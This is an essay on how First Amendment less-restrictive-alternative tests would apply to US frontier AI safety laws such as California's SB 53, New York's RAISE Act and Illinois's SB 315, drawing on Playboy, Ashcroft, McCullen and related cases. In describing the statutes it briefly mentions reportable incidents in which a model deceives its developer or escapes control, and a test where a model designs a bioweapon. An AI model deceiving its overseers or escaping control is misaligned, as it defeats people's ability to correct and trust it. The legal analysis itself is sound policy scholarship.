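# Less restrictive alternatives and the constitutionality of frontier AI safety laws

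## The test and the AI duties it would be applied to

In American constitutional law, a less restrictive alternative is another measure that would serve the same goal as a challenged law while placing a smaller burden on protected speech. The First Amendment bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts can strike down a law that burdens speech if a less restrictive alternative exists. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety mandates for AI. These are legal duties on developers, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, that aim to prevent severe harm. Members of Congress are drafting stricter mandates. If these duties burden speech, a government may have to defend them against milder measures that a developer can plausibly name.

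In the 2024 Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein describe a state that orders a developer to test a new model before release. In the test, experts get the model to design a novel bioweapon, so the developer must either block such requests or shelve the model. The scholars thought the order lawful even though nobody then knew a reliable way to block the requests. A developer might argue that building a bioweapon is already a crime, so the state could prosecute the few people who try and leave everyone else free to use the model. The state would reply that prosecution comes too late for the people the weapon kills. The level of scrutiny determines whether a judge has to weigh these arguments and which side loses if the evidence is weak.

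### Levels of scrutiny and the burden of proof

The First Amendment protects most of what people say, write, publish and show, as well as the choice to stay silent. The few exceptions include incitement to imminent violence, true threats, fraud, and speech that forms part of a crime.

A content-based law, such as a ban on leaflets about elections, applies to speech because of its subject, message or viewpoint. A content-neutral law, such as a volume limit on loudspeakers, applies regardless of what the speaker says. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to pursue it by the least restrictive means. Under this test, the law is unconstitutional if even one less restrictive measure would work as well.

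Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws and to laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. The formula that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein quote requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a burden on speech "no greater than is essential" to that interest. Courts do not read this language literally, though it sounds like strict scrutiny. The government need not choose the mildest measure, as long as the one it chooses does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) and *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) bear on how much it must still show about the measures it passed over. Commercial speech has its own tests, and the most lenient, *Zauderer* review, covers compelled disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. When a law burdens no protected speech, courts apply rational-basis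 review and uphold it if any legitimate purpose could plausibly explain it.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) class a government order keeping AI research secret as a classic prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They class a licensing scheme for AI models as an administrative prior restraint, and expect courts to permit it because its procedures protect the applicant. That may be optimistic, because when the Supreme Court worked out those procedures for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required a decision within a brief, fixed period. An agency that has to test a model for dangerous capabilities could find such a deadline hard to meet.

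The burden of proof shifts during a case. Under *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), a person who claims protection for conduct must first show that the First Amendment applies to it. The government must then justify the burden on speech, under both strict and intermediate scrutiny. In strict-scrutiny cases such as *United States v. Playboy* (2000) and *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the government had to prove that the plausible alternatives would fall short. Under rational-basis review, by contrast, the challenger must rule out every conceivable justification, and the government need not produce any evidence. So unless the developer in the bioweapon case persuades the judge that the order burdens speech, its point about prosecuting criminals is one for the legislature rather than the court.

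### Four kinds of safety mandate

Safety mandates impose four kinds of duties on developers, which real statutes combine: publishing information, reporting to an authority, testing for and mitigating risks, and obtaining approval.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish information. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they set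 thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test for them, apply mitigations and secure unreleased model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine a model's behaviour). By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form does not count. The law lets developers set their own thresholds and mitigations, but a large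 developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, a milder measure than a mandate, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The goal a state names affects which alternatives are relevant. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy to draw on. Prosecuting criminals is a poor substitute for that, since it produces little evidence about a model before somebody misuses it. If the state instead defends a mandate as a way to prevent attacks, prosecution becomes a real alternative, and so does publication alone when the mandate requires more than that.

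Reporting duties require developers to give information to an agency, mostly without making it public. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), allows 72 hours, and the report goes to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke deception. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests.

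The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred releases that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

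The clearest American example of a duty to test and mitigate is in a failed California bill, SB 1047. The mid-2024 version that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein analysed required developers of frontier models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling a mass-casualty bioweapon, or to take precautions that kept users from exploiting those capabilities. Developers can hardly control what users do with openly released weights, so the bill would have restricted some open releases. The final text replaced the certificate with a duty of reasonable care and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the trade group CCIA, attributes the veto to worries that the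 bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom then convened an expert group whose recommendations led to SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called much narrower.

Illinois has since gone beyond the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This is much less demanding than a safety standard set by the state. Illinois uses the same $500 million threshold, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety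 Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

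None of the three states makes a developer wait for an official to judge its model safe. New York comes closest. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for violations. But the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to refuse it because a model looks dangerous. Full pre-deployment approval remains a proposal. Mark and Scher propose a system modeled on aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing, which would require official approval before training, before the release of weights and before customers get access. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a draft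 bill to impose a duty of care on developers and let the government stop the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still discussing the extent of the power.

The same draft is one of several federal attempts to override state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes an order that told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and White House advisers to draft preemption legislation. A federal AI Litigation Task Force followed in January 2026, and Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws it might challenge. Neither the order nor the task force can suspend a state statute without a court ruling or a valid federal law. In June, Roll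 Call (2026) reported on a House bill that would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use and deployment. As late as October, John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, treated the three state laws as the enacted framework and called mandated transparency the right starting point. Preemption would not settle the speech question, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

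### Whether a mandate burdens speech

Developers can most easily invoke the First Amendment against duties to publish, because a framework on a company's website contains the company's own words, which the state has ordered it to write. The AI company xAI made this kind of compelled-speech argument against California's training-data disclosure law in *xAI v. Bonta*. To invoke the First Amendment against duties to test, mitigate or obtain approval, a developer must show that the model or its output is speech, and scholars disagree about whether either is.

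Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), are inclined to protect AI outputs as speech. They accept that an AI program has no constitutional rights, but argue that people's rights are at stake. Its creators may be speaking through it and, more importantly, its users have a right to hear what it produces and to use it in their own speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein answer that an output is nobody's message. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing, and can offer an opinion that everyone at the company rejects. They treat such systems as tools for expression, which receive weaker protection than speech itself. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because they concede that listeners have rights and that a court would rightly strike down a law against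 AI criticism of the government, but they oppose applying strict scrutiny to a safety rule.

Commentators also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights and algorithms. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, regards the weights of a language model as pure speech because they encode a body of human writing that people selected with care. He argues that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He thinks weights can be speech even though nobody can read them in raw form, since nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either. He regards algorithms as mostly instructions, which get only intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher take nearly the opposite view, that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms and probably doesn't protect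 the weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, the 1990s encryption litigation in which a federal district court treated software as speech but the appeals court declined to extend the idea to object code, the form that instructs a machine. *Bernstein* never became binding precedent.

Paradis's argument also has a gap between treating weights as speech and applying strict scrutiny. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of what a model has learned, so a court could accept that weights are speech and still find the threshold content-neutral. A challenger would do better to target the definition of catastrophic risk, because whether a model provides expert-level help with a weapon depends partly on the content of its output.

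Many safety duties may regulate conduct. Securing model weights against theft, running an evaluation and keeping incident logs are actions, and any effect on speech is incidental. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market to a burn ban in a dry year, which is lawful even if it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. The comparison fits security duties well, but it fits less well when the government orders a company to withhold a model because of the answers it gives. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on aiding terrorist groups because the aid in that case consisted of communicating a message, though it upheld the ban.

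Mark and Scher say it is an open legal question whether software and model development are protected. If courts decide that neither is, they will not need to compare most testing and approval duties with less restrictive alternatives, and legislatures may choose freely among the options. The rest of the analysis assumes that some heightened scrutiny applies.

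## How strict scrutiny compares a law with its alternatives

Under strict scrutiny, the challenger must first propose an alternative to the law but has little to prove about it. A developer suing over a content-based safety mandate would name a plausible milder measure, such as prosecuting people who misuse AI models. The judge would ask whether that measure restricts protected speech less than the mandate does. If so, the state must prove that the measure would also be less effective. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court majority said that pointing out flaws in the alternative does not meet this burden. The law itself will usually have flaws too, so the government has to show that the alternative would work less well than the law.

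Under strict scrutiny, a law is unconstitutional if some available alternative would burden less protected speech and serve the government's goal at least as effectively.

The government therefore has to rule out every plausible alternative the challenger proposes. If nobody knows whether E(A) is lower than E(L), the law fails strict scrutiny. The rule also ignores the size of the differences. On a literal reading, an alternative that would burden a tenth as much speech but work very slightly less well does not defeat the law.

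The rule took shape in cases about keeping pornography from children. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on indecent "dial-a-porn" telephone messages. The Federal Communications Commission had already developed a less restrictive system of credit cards, access codes and scrambling, and Congress had no evidence of how well it worked. *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) ended Congress's first attempt to restrict indecency online, the Communications Decency Act, and supplied the wording that later courts use. A law that burdens speech between adults cannot stand if a less restrictive measure "would be at least as effective" in serving its purpose. Justice Anthony Kennedy (2000) noted in his majority opinion in *Playboy* that even the prospect that screening software might soon be widely available had counted against the act.

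### Playboy and blocking on request

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned signal bleed on cable television. Cable companies scrambled adult channels so that only paying customers could watch them, but older analog equipment did this imperfectly, and pictures or sound sometimes leaked into the homes of people who had not subscribed. Children in those homes could see or hear pornography.

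Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required cable operators to protect those children by either scrambling sexually oriented channels completely or showing them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., which the Court called time channelling. Better scrambling was too expensive for many systems, so most operators (69 percent in one survey) showed the channels only at night. Adults in those areas lost the channels for two-thirds of the day, whether or not they had children. The loss was substantial, since households did 30 to 50 percent of their adult viewing before 10 p.m.

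The milder alternative was in the same act. Section 504 required operators to block any channel, free of charge, for any subscriber who asked. For about 14 months in 1996 and 1997, a court order kept the government from enforcing section 505, so section 504 operated alone. Fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers requested blocking during that time, and Kennedy wrote that the public had greeted the option "with a collective yawn".

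The government treated the low take-up as proof that blocking on request did not work. The trial court thought that cable companies might instead have failed to tell customers about the option, or that signal bleed might have worried fewer families than Congress supposed. The government had to prove its own explanation to save section 505. But the trial court found the evidence equally consistent with signal bleed being a minor problem, and it could not tell whether customers had received adequate notice. Kennedy, writing for five justices, concluded that the case was at best a draw and that "the tie goes to free expression".

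The government also had little evidence of the extent of the problem. It had a handful of complaints from 16 years of broadcasting, and an expert's estimate that 29.5 million children lived in homes that signal bleed could reach. Nobody had surveyed homes to learn how many it did reach. Congress had added section 505 by floor amendment, without a hearing. Nobody had compared time channelling with blocking, either. Time channelling did nothing about signal bleed after 10 p.m., when some children still watch television unsupervised, whereas blocking worked at all hours.

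The alternative that defeated section 505 was the trial court's idea of a well-publicised version of section 504, with inserts in monthly bills and advertisements on other channels. This version did not yet fully exist, and government lawyers objected that it was hypothetical and that nobody had shown it would succeed. Kennedy replied that the trial court did not have to predict how much the added publicity would help. Once the challenger had offered a plausible alternative, the government had to prove it ineffective.

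Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters (his opinion is on FindLaw), thought the two sections served different goals. Section 504 helped parents who knew about signal bleed and called the cable company, while Section 505 also protected children whose parents were at work, unaware or slow to act. He cited complaints of long waits on the phone and failed installations, which better notice would not fix.

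Breyer also saw a problem with the alternative, section 504. Evidence at trial indicated that if more than 6 percent of subscribers asked for blocking, the cost would force Playboy off the air. Section 504 would therefore protect few children if few households used it, and could silence more speech than section 505 did if many used it. In terms of the rule, raising E(A) would also raise B(A). The majority answered that no evidence showed so many households would ask, and that Playboy itself was willing to pay for an effective section 504. Because the government bore the burden of proof, that answer settled the point, but the same problem could arise with any alternative that burdens speakers more as it becomes more effective.

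### Ashcroft and the commission's scores

After *Reno*, Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) of 1998. Anyone who knowingly posted material "harmful to minors" on the web for commercial purposes faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. Publishers had a defense if they proved they had kept minors out with a credit card requirement, an adult access code or another reasonable check. Web publishers and civil liberties groups sued, and a federal trial judge issued a preliminary injunction in February 1999. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction 5–4 in 2004.

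The challengers' main alternative was filtering software, which the majority thought clearly burdened speech less than the law did. Filters restrict what a family receives and leave the speech available to everyone else. Adults without children can see it without identifying themselves or giving a credit card number, and parents can turn the filter off. Promoting filters also does not criminalize any speech, so publishers have much less reason to censor themselves.

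The majority thought filters might well be more effective too. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the material harmful to minors came from abroad, where COPA did not apply. More publishers could move overseas if the law took effect. A filter can block a foreign page as easily as an American one, and it can cover email as well as the web. Some minors also had credit cards and could pass an age check.

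COPA had also created a commission to compare ways of protecting children online, and its report of October 2000 scored them for effectiveness.

| Measure | Effectiveness score | Burden on adults and publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a server | 7.4 | Adults need not use it |
| Filter on the user's computer | 6.5 | Adults can switch it off |
| Independent adult-ID check | 5.9 | Adults must identify themselves |
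| Credit card check | 5.5 | Adults must supply a card number |

Here the law L is the age checks, and the alternatives are the filters. Even the weaker filter, on users' computers, scored higher than the stronger age check, an ID check (6.5 to 5.9). Filters also burden less speech, so both conditions of the rule hold and COPA fails. If the commission had given filters on users' computers 5.8, the government could have argued that they fell short of an ID check, but the server filter would still have defeated the law. Without any scores, the government would have been in the same position as in *Playboy*, with nothing to show that filters were worse.

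The scores are a crude measure of the statute because they rate kinds of technology, while COPA's effect also depended on how many websites it reached and how many complied. But correcting for this would lower the law's score, since an age check on American sites does nothing about foreign ones.

The government bore the burden even before trial. A challenger seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it is likely to win. The majority reasoned that because the government would bear the burden at trial, the challengers were likely to win unless the government had shown that their proposed alternatives were less effective than the law. A state defending a new AI safety mandate under strict scrutiny would therefore need evidence about the alternatives at the first hearing, perhaps before the law took effect.

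The U.S. Supreme Court sent the COPA case back for trial rather than striking the law down for good, partly because the trial judge's findings were five years old. The internet had grown from 36.7 million host computers in July 1998 to 233.1 million in January 2004, and filters had probably improved. Congress had also passed two laws that might count as alternatives, one against misleading domain names and one creating a child-safe "Dot Kids" domain. Old findings can make either side's case look better than it is, because both the problem and the alternatives may have changed. This would be a serious difficulty in a frontier AI case, because a finding about what models can do or how well a safeguard works could be out of date before the first appeal.

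### What the trial found

The same judge, Lowell Reed, heard four weeks of evidence in late 2006. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* (2007), he found that about half of sexually explicit websites were foreign, up from the earlier estimate of 40 percent, and that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material.

Individual filters varied more than that figure suggests. The government's experts tested them on pages drawn at random from search-engine indexes. AOL's filter blocked about 91 percent of the sexually explicit pages, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the pages that were not explicit. The other filters blocked between 40 and 88 percent of the explicit pages. Reed did not trust the figures on wrongly blocked pages, because the experts sometimes counted a page as wrongly blocked when the filter had correctly blocked it for something else,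 such as violence. He also considered failing to block pornography more important than blocking harmless sites, given the law's purpose, and parents could unblock harmless sites themselves.

Reed found no evidence that any product on the market could reliably establish an internet user's age. Payment card associations prohibited websites from using credit or debit cards to verify age. The government estimated that 22 percent of minors aged 12 to 17 could use a traditional payment card, while the challengers estimated that about half of minors had access to cards.

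Some of the evidence most damaging to the government's case came from its own documents. In October 1998 the Justice Department had warned Congress that enforcing COPA could draw prosecutors away from child pornography cases, and that it was unclear whether the law would do much to limit minors' access. The House committee behind the bill had also misquoted *Sable* in its report. It presented the Supreme Court as finding that technological checks on dial-a-porn "would be extremely effective", but left out the sentence's opening words, "For all we know from this record".

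Reed permanently blocked COPA. The government did not contest his factual findings on appeal, and a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the result in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008). The panel read the Supreme Court as treating restrictiveness and effectiveness as "separate matters", and found that filters were both less restrictive and more effective than COPA.

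The government's best remaining evidence was a study showing that only 54 percent of parents used filters. The judges replied that filter use had risen 65 percent in four years, and that most parents without a filter trusted their children and saw no need to use one. Some used other methods, such as keeping the computer in the living room. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in January 2009, so COPA never took effect. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court narrowed the precedent by treating COPA as, in effect, a ban on speech to adults, and it applied an easier test to a Texas age-check law.

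### Which baseline to use

Breyer dissented in *Ashcroft*, mainly because he thought the Court had used the wrong baseline. Families could already buy filters when Congress passed COPA, and children were still seeing pornography. He therefore considered filters part of the status quo, so striking down COPA in their favour amounted to telling Congress to do nothing. He thought the Court should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks.

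The majority said that a court should assume the government may pursue its goal, then look for the least restrictive effective means of doing so. It refused to start from existing conditions, reasoning that almost any restriction adds something to what is already in place, so the government could use that approach to justify "[a]ny restriction on speech".

The majority also rejected the argument that filters were merely the status quo. Congress could not require parents to use filters, but it could give schools and libraries strong incentives to use them, support better products and promote them to parents. Congress had not yet tried filters backed by such a programme. On this reasoning, a measure can count as an alternative even if the government can only encourage it. An AI developer might likewise propose that a state promote voluntary testing instead of requiring it.

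The result depends heavily on the baseline, as a rough calculation with the trial's figures shows. Suppose filters stop 95 percent of explicit material in the 54 percent of homes that use them and none elsewhere, which is about 51 percent overall. Suppose also that COPA stops all explicit material from American sites and none from the foreign half, which is 50 percent overall. On the majority's comparison of each measure alone, filters do slightly better. But filters and COPA together would stop about 76 percent, because COPA would halve the 49 percent that filters don't stop. On Breyer's comparison, COPA therefore adds about 25 percentage points.

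These assumptions overstate how well COPA would have worked, since many minors could have passed the age checks and the law did not cover free sites or email. They also leave out any gain from promoting filters. More realistic numbers would reduce the 25 points, but probably not to zero.

Breyer's second objection was that judges can nearly always imagine a less restrictive alternative. The government could give every family a free computer with a filter installed, hire people to train parents and spend millions on better software. These measures might work very well, but he did not think the Constitution required the government "to disprove the existence of magic solutions". He quoted an earlier remark by Justice Harry Blackmun that a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" if he could not think of a slightly less drastic measure.

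The majority answered that an alternative must be plausible, available and effective. Filters met that standard fairly easily because they were real products that a commission set up by Congress had already rated. But the majority did not say how much public money an alternative may cost before it stops being available, so Breyer's objection on that point remains unanswered.

His predictions had a mixed record. He doubted that a trial would produce new evidence, but it produced a great deal. He also asked what statute could pass the test if COPA did not, since Congress had drafted COPA to answer each criticism in *Reno*. The majority insisted that the government might still prove its case on remand, but the government never did.

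### Whether "equally effective" means equal

Eugene Volokh addressed the baseline dispute in a blog post, *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (Volokh 2004), the month the Court decided *Ashcroft*. He agrees that filters alone would be better than COPA alone. But he argues that if the test is supposed to catch unnecessary restrictions, it has to compare filters alone with filters plus COPA. Even careful parents do not know whether the computers at their children's friends' houses have filters. COPA would give those children some protection that filters could not, so in his view the law is necessary to get that protection.

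Volokh objects that by calling filters at least as effective as COPA, the majority suggested that the public could keep its speech without giving up any protection for children. He thinks that was probably untrue. But he does not conclude that the Court should have upheld COPA, because the extra protection might be too small to justify the burden on speech, or parents might rely on the law and give up their filters.

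The Third Circuit heard a version of this argument in 2008, when the government said Congress could use both a belt and suspenders. The judges adopted the challengers' reply that if the belt works at least as well, the government cannot prosecute people for not wearing suspenders. That reply does not address Volokh's point that the two together may work better than either alone.

Courts therefore do not seem to require an alternative to match everything that the law would add to existing protections. In *Playboy*, Kennedy accepted that some children would still see signal bleed under a blocking scheme. He could call blocking a sufficient alternative largely because of how he defined the goal. If the aim is to help parents who want a channel blocked, then a child whose parents know about the option and ignore it does not count as a failure. Breyer counted that child, and so he thought blocking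 on request fell well short. The Third Circuit made a similar move when it treated parents' decisions not to use filters as reasonable choices. (The move is harder to make for AI misuse, where the victims choose nothing.)

Breyer would have openly weighed a law's burden on speech against its benefits. In *Playboy* he asked whether the harm to speech was "out of proportion" to the benefits, given the alternatives. He therefore needed to know how large the burden was, and he spent much of his *Ashcroft* dissent arguing that COPA reached little beyond legally obscene material. The majority needed to know only which option burdened speech less, and it thought filters did, however broadly one read the statute. The official rule is simpler to apply than Breyer's, but courts using it make an unstated judgment about how much lost protection to tolerate.

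### A law that survived

Governments sometimes win under strict scrutiny. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a Florida rule that barred candidates for elected judgeships from personally asking for campaign money. The state bar had disciplined Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for a county court, for mailing voters a signed letter that asked for donations and posting it online. Chief Justice John Roberts applied strict scrutiny in his opinion for the Court, though Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who voted with the majority, would have used a more lenient test.

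Florida wanted to preserve public confidence in its judges. Williams-Yulee argued that the state could instead make judges step aside from cases involving their donors, or limit the size of donations. Roberts thought that a strict duty to step aside could leave some courts short of judges, and that a flood of motions to remove judges would itself damage public confidence. Florida already limited donations, but a limit did not address the problem of a future judge personally asking lawyers and litigants for money. Williams-Yulee also suggested banning only requests made face to face. Roberts declined to sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, since the Constitution required the rule to be narrowly tailored but not "perfectly tailored".

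Florida produced nothing comparable to the commission's scores. Roberts accepted that public confidence in judges does not "lend itself to proof by documentary record", and he rejected the alternatives by reasoning about how they would work. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that nobody had offered evidence that the ban would improve public trust. The small burden probably helped Florida, since candidates could still say anything else about their campaigns and their committees could ask for the money.

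A state defending an AI safety mandate would want to rely on *Williams-Yulee*, because it too might lack a history of the harm it hopes to prevent. The analogy is weaker for a model's safeguards, because testers can measure how often the safeguards stop a dangerous request, whereas public confidence in judges is hard to measure. A judge could reasonably expect the state to produce those test results, and might apply *Playboy* if the state had not tried to get them.

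## What intermediate scrutiny still asks about alternatives

A state defending an AI safety mandate can avoid most of the requirements of *Playboy* if it persuades the judge to apply intermediate scrutiny. The developer then cannot win just by naming a milder measure that would work as well. The state must still address alternatives to some extent, though the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about how much.

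In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected the least-restrictive-means requirement for content-neutral rules. LSU Law's *Must Regulations of Mass Gatherings be the Least Intrusive?* recounts that Rock Against Racism held yearly concerts in Central Park with its own sound equipment and technicians. Other park users and nearby residents complained about the noise, and the city once cut the power after the group ignored requests to turn the volume down. New York then required performers to use the city's equipment and technician. An appeals court objected that the city could have told the group's own technician to stay below a set volume. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a "less-restrictive-alternative analysis" has no place in judging a content-neutral rule on the time, place or manner of speech.

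Two conditions took its place. The government must show that it would achieve its goal less effectively without the rule. The rule also must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, so it fails if a substantial portion of that burden does not advance the goal.

The first condition compares having the rule with not having it, which is the baseline Breyer wanted in *Ashcroft*. In the rough COPA calculation, the about 25 percentage points that age checks added to filters would have met this condition, however well filters worked alone.

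In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994 and 1997), the Court applied the same tailoring rule to a federal law that made cable companies carry local broadcast channels, and it told judges to defer to Congress's predictions. Legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete, so a court should accept their findings if these are reasonable and rest on substantial evidence. In *Playboy*, the Court resolved evenly balanced evidence in favor of free expression, but under *Turner* a legislature can probably choose between two plausible readings of the same evidence. That would help a state whose experts disagree about how dangerous the next models will be.

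### The Massachusetts buffer zones

A law can still fail this test because of the alternatives available to the government. The Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law for this reason in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). The 2007 law made it a crime to stand on a public street or sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance or driveway during business hours. Patients, clinic staff, police and people walking past were exempt.

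The state had used a weaker rule since 2000. Within 18 feet of an entrance, nobody could come within six feet of another person to protest, counsel or offer a leaflet without that person's consent. Boston police captain William Evans told legislators that the area became as crowded as "a goalie's crease", so his officers could not tell who had approached whom. They had made about five arrests. He said a fixed zone would "make our job so much easier".

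Eleanor McCullen stood outside the Boston clinic and tried to talk women out of abortions in quiet, friendly conversations. The new zone kept her and the other challengers off 56 feet of sidewalk. Jean Zarrella, another challenger, estimated that she had about 100 successful conversations before 2007 and none since.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, considered the law content-neutral because a person could break it by standing silently in the wrong place. He said it might have been content-based if officials had needed to examine what people said to decide whether they had broken it. The same might have been true if the state had been trying to prevent harm caused by listeners' reactions to the speech, but crowds block doors whether or not anyone listens to them.

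Roberts then listed what Massachusetts could have done instead. The same act already made it a crime to obstruct someone's way into a clinic, and the challengers did not contest that provision. The state could copy the federal law against force, threats and physical obstruction at clinics, as about a dozen other states had. It could also copy New York City, which makes it a crime to follow and harass someone within 15 feet of a clinic. Local ordinances already covered people who blocked driveways. Judges could issue injunctions against particular troublemakers without restricting anyone else. If a crowd blocked a door without meaning to, a law could let the police order it to disperse. The state's lawyers could not name any other state with fixed zones around clinics, which made Roberts suspect that Massachusetts had passed over milder options too readily.

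The state replied that it had tried other approaches without success, but it had little evidence of trying. It could not cite any prosecution under its existing laws in at least 17 years, and its latest injunctions dated from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from the Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, yet the law put zones around every clinic in the state. Its lawyers called individual prosecutions impractical, but Evans had testified that his officers knew "all the players", and the attorney general had shown legislators video of people who seemed to be breaking the law. Roberts did not see why the state couldn't use such evidence in court.

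Officials also complained that obstruction laws require proof of intent. Roberts thought an officer could settle the question of intent by ordering the person to move. He agreed that a painted line is easier to enforce, but that was not enough, because the government has to demonstrate that measures burdening substantially less speech "would fail to achieve the government's interests". *Burson v. Freeman* had upheld campaign-free zones around polling places, but Roberts distinguished it, partly because voter intimidation is harder to detect.

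### How close this comes to strict scrutiny

The burden of proof in *McCullen* looks much like the one in *Playboy*. But Roberts repeated that a content-neutral law need not be the least restrictive option, and said Massachusetts did not have to enact any of the measures on his list.

The main difference from strict scrutiny is that an alternative must spare substantially more speech under *McCullen*. Under strict scrutiny, an equally effective alternative defeats the law even if it spares only a little. Oddly, the wording of *McCullen* is harder on the government when the alternative is less effective than the law. Suppose a milder measure would do 90 percent as much good. Under strict scrutiny as *Ashcroft* states it, the government wins by proving the shortfall. Under *McCullen*, it has to prove that the measure would "fail", and a judge might well say that 90 percent is not failure. Roberts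 probably did not mean to make the easier test harder. The state in that case had hardly used its existing laws, so he did not need to say how large a shortfall counts as failure.

The case seems to again require governments to try or study milder measures, though not to choose the mildest. Roberts faulted Massachusetts both for not seriously using the tools it had and for not considering methods that worked elsewhere. An AI mandate could fare better. California's finding that voluntary frameworks were inconsistent is at least evidence of how a milder measure worked in practice. A state that went straight to pre-deployment approval would have less evidence of this kind.

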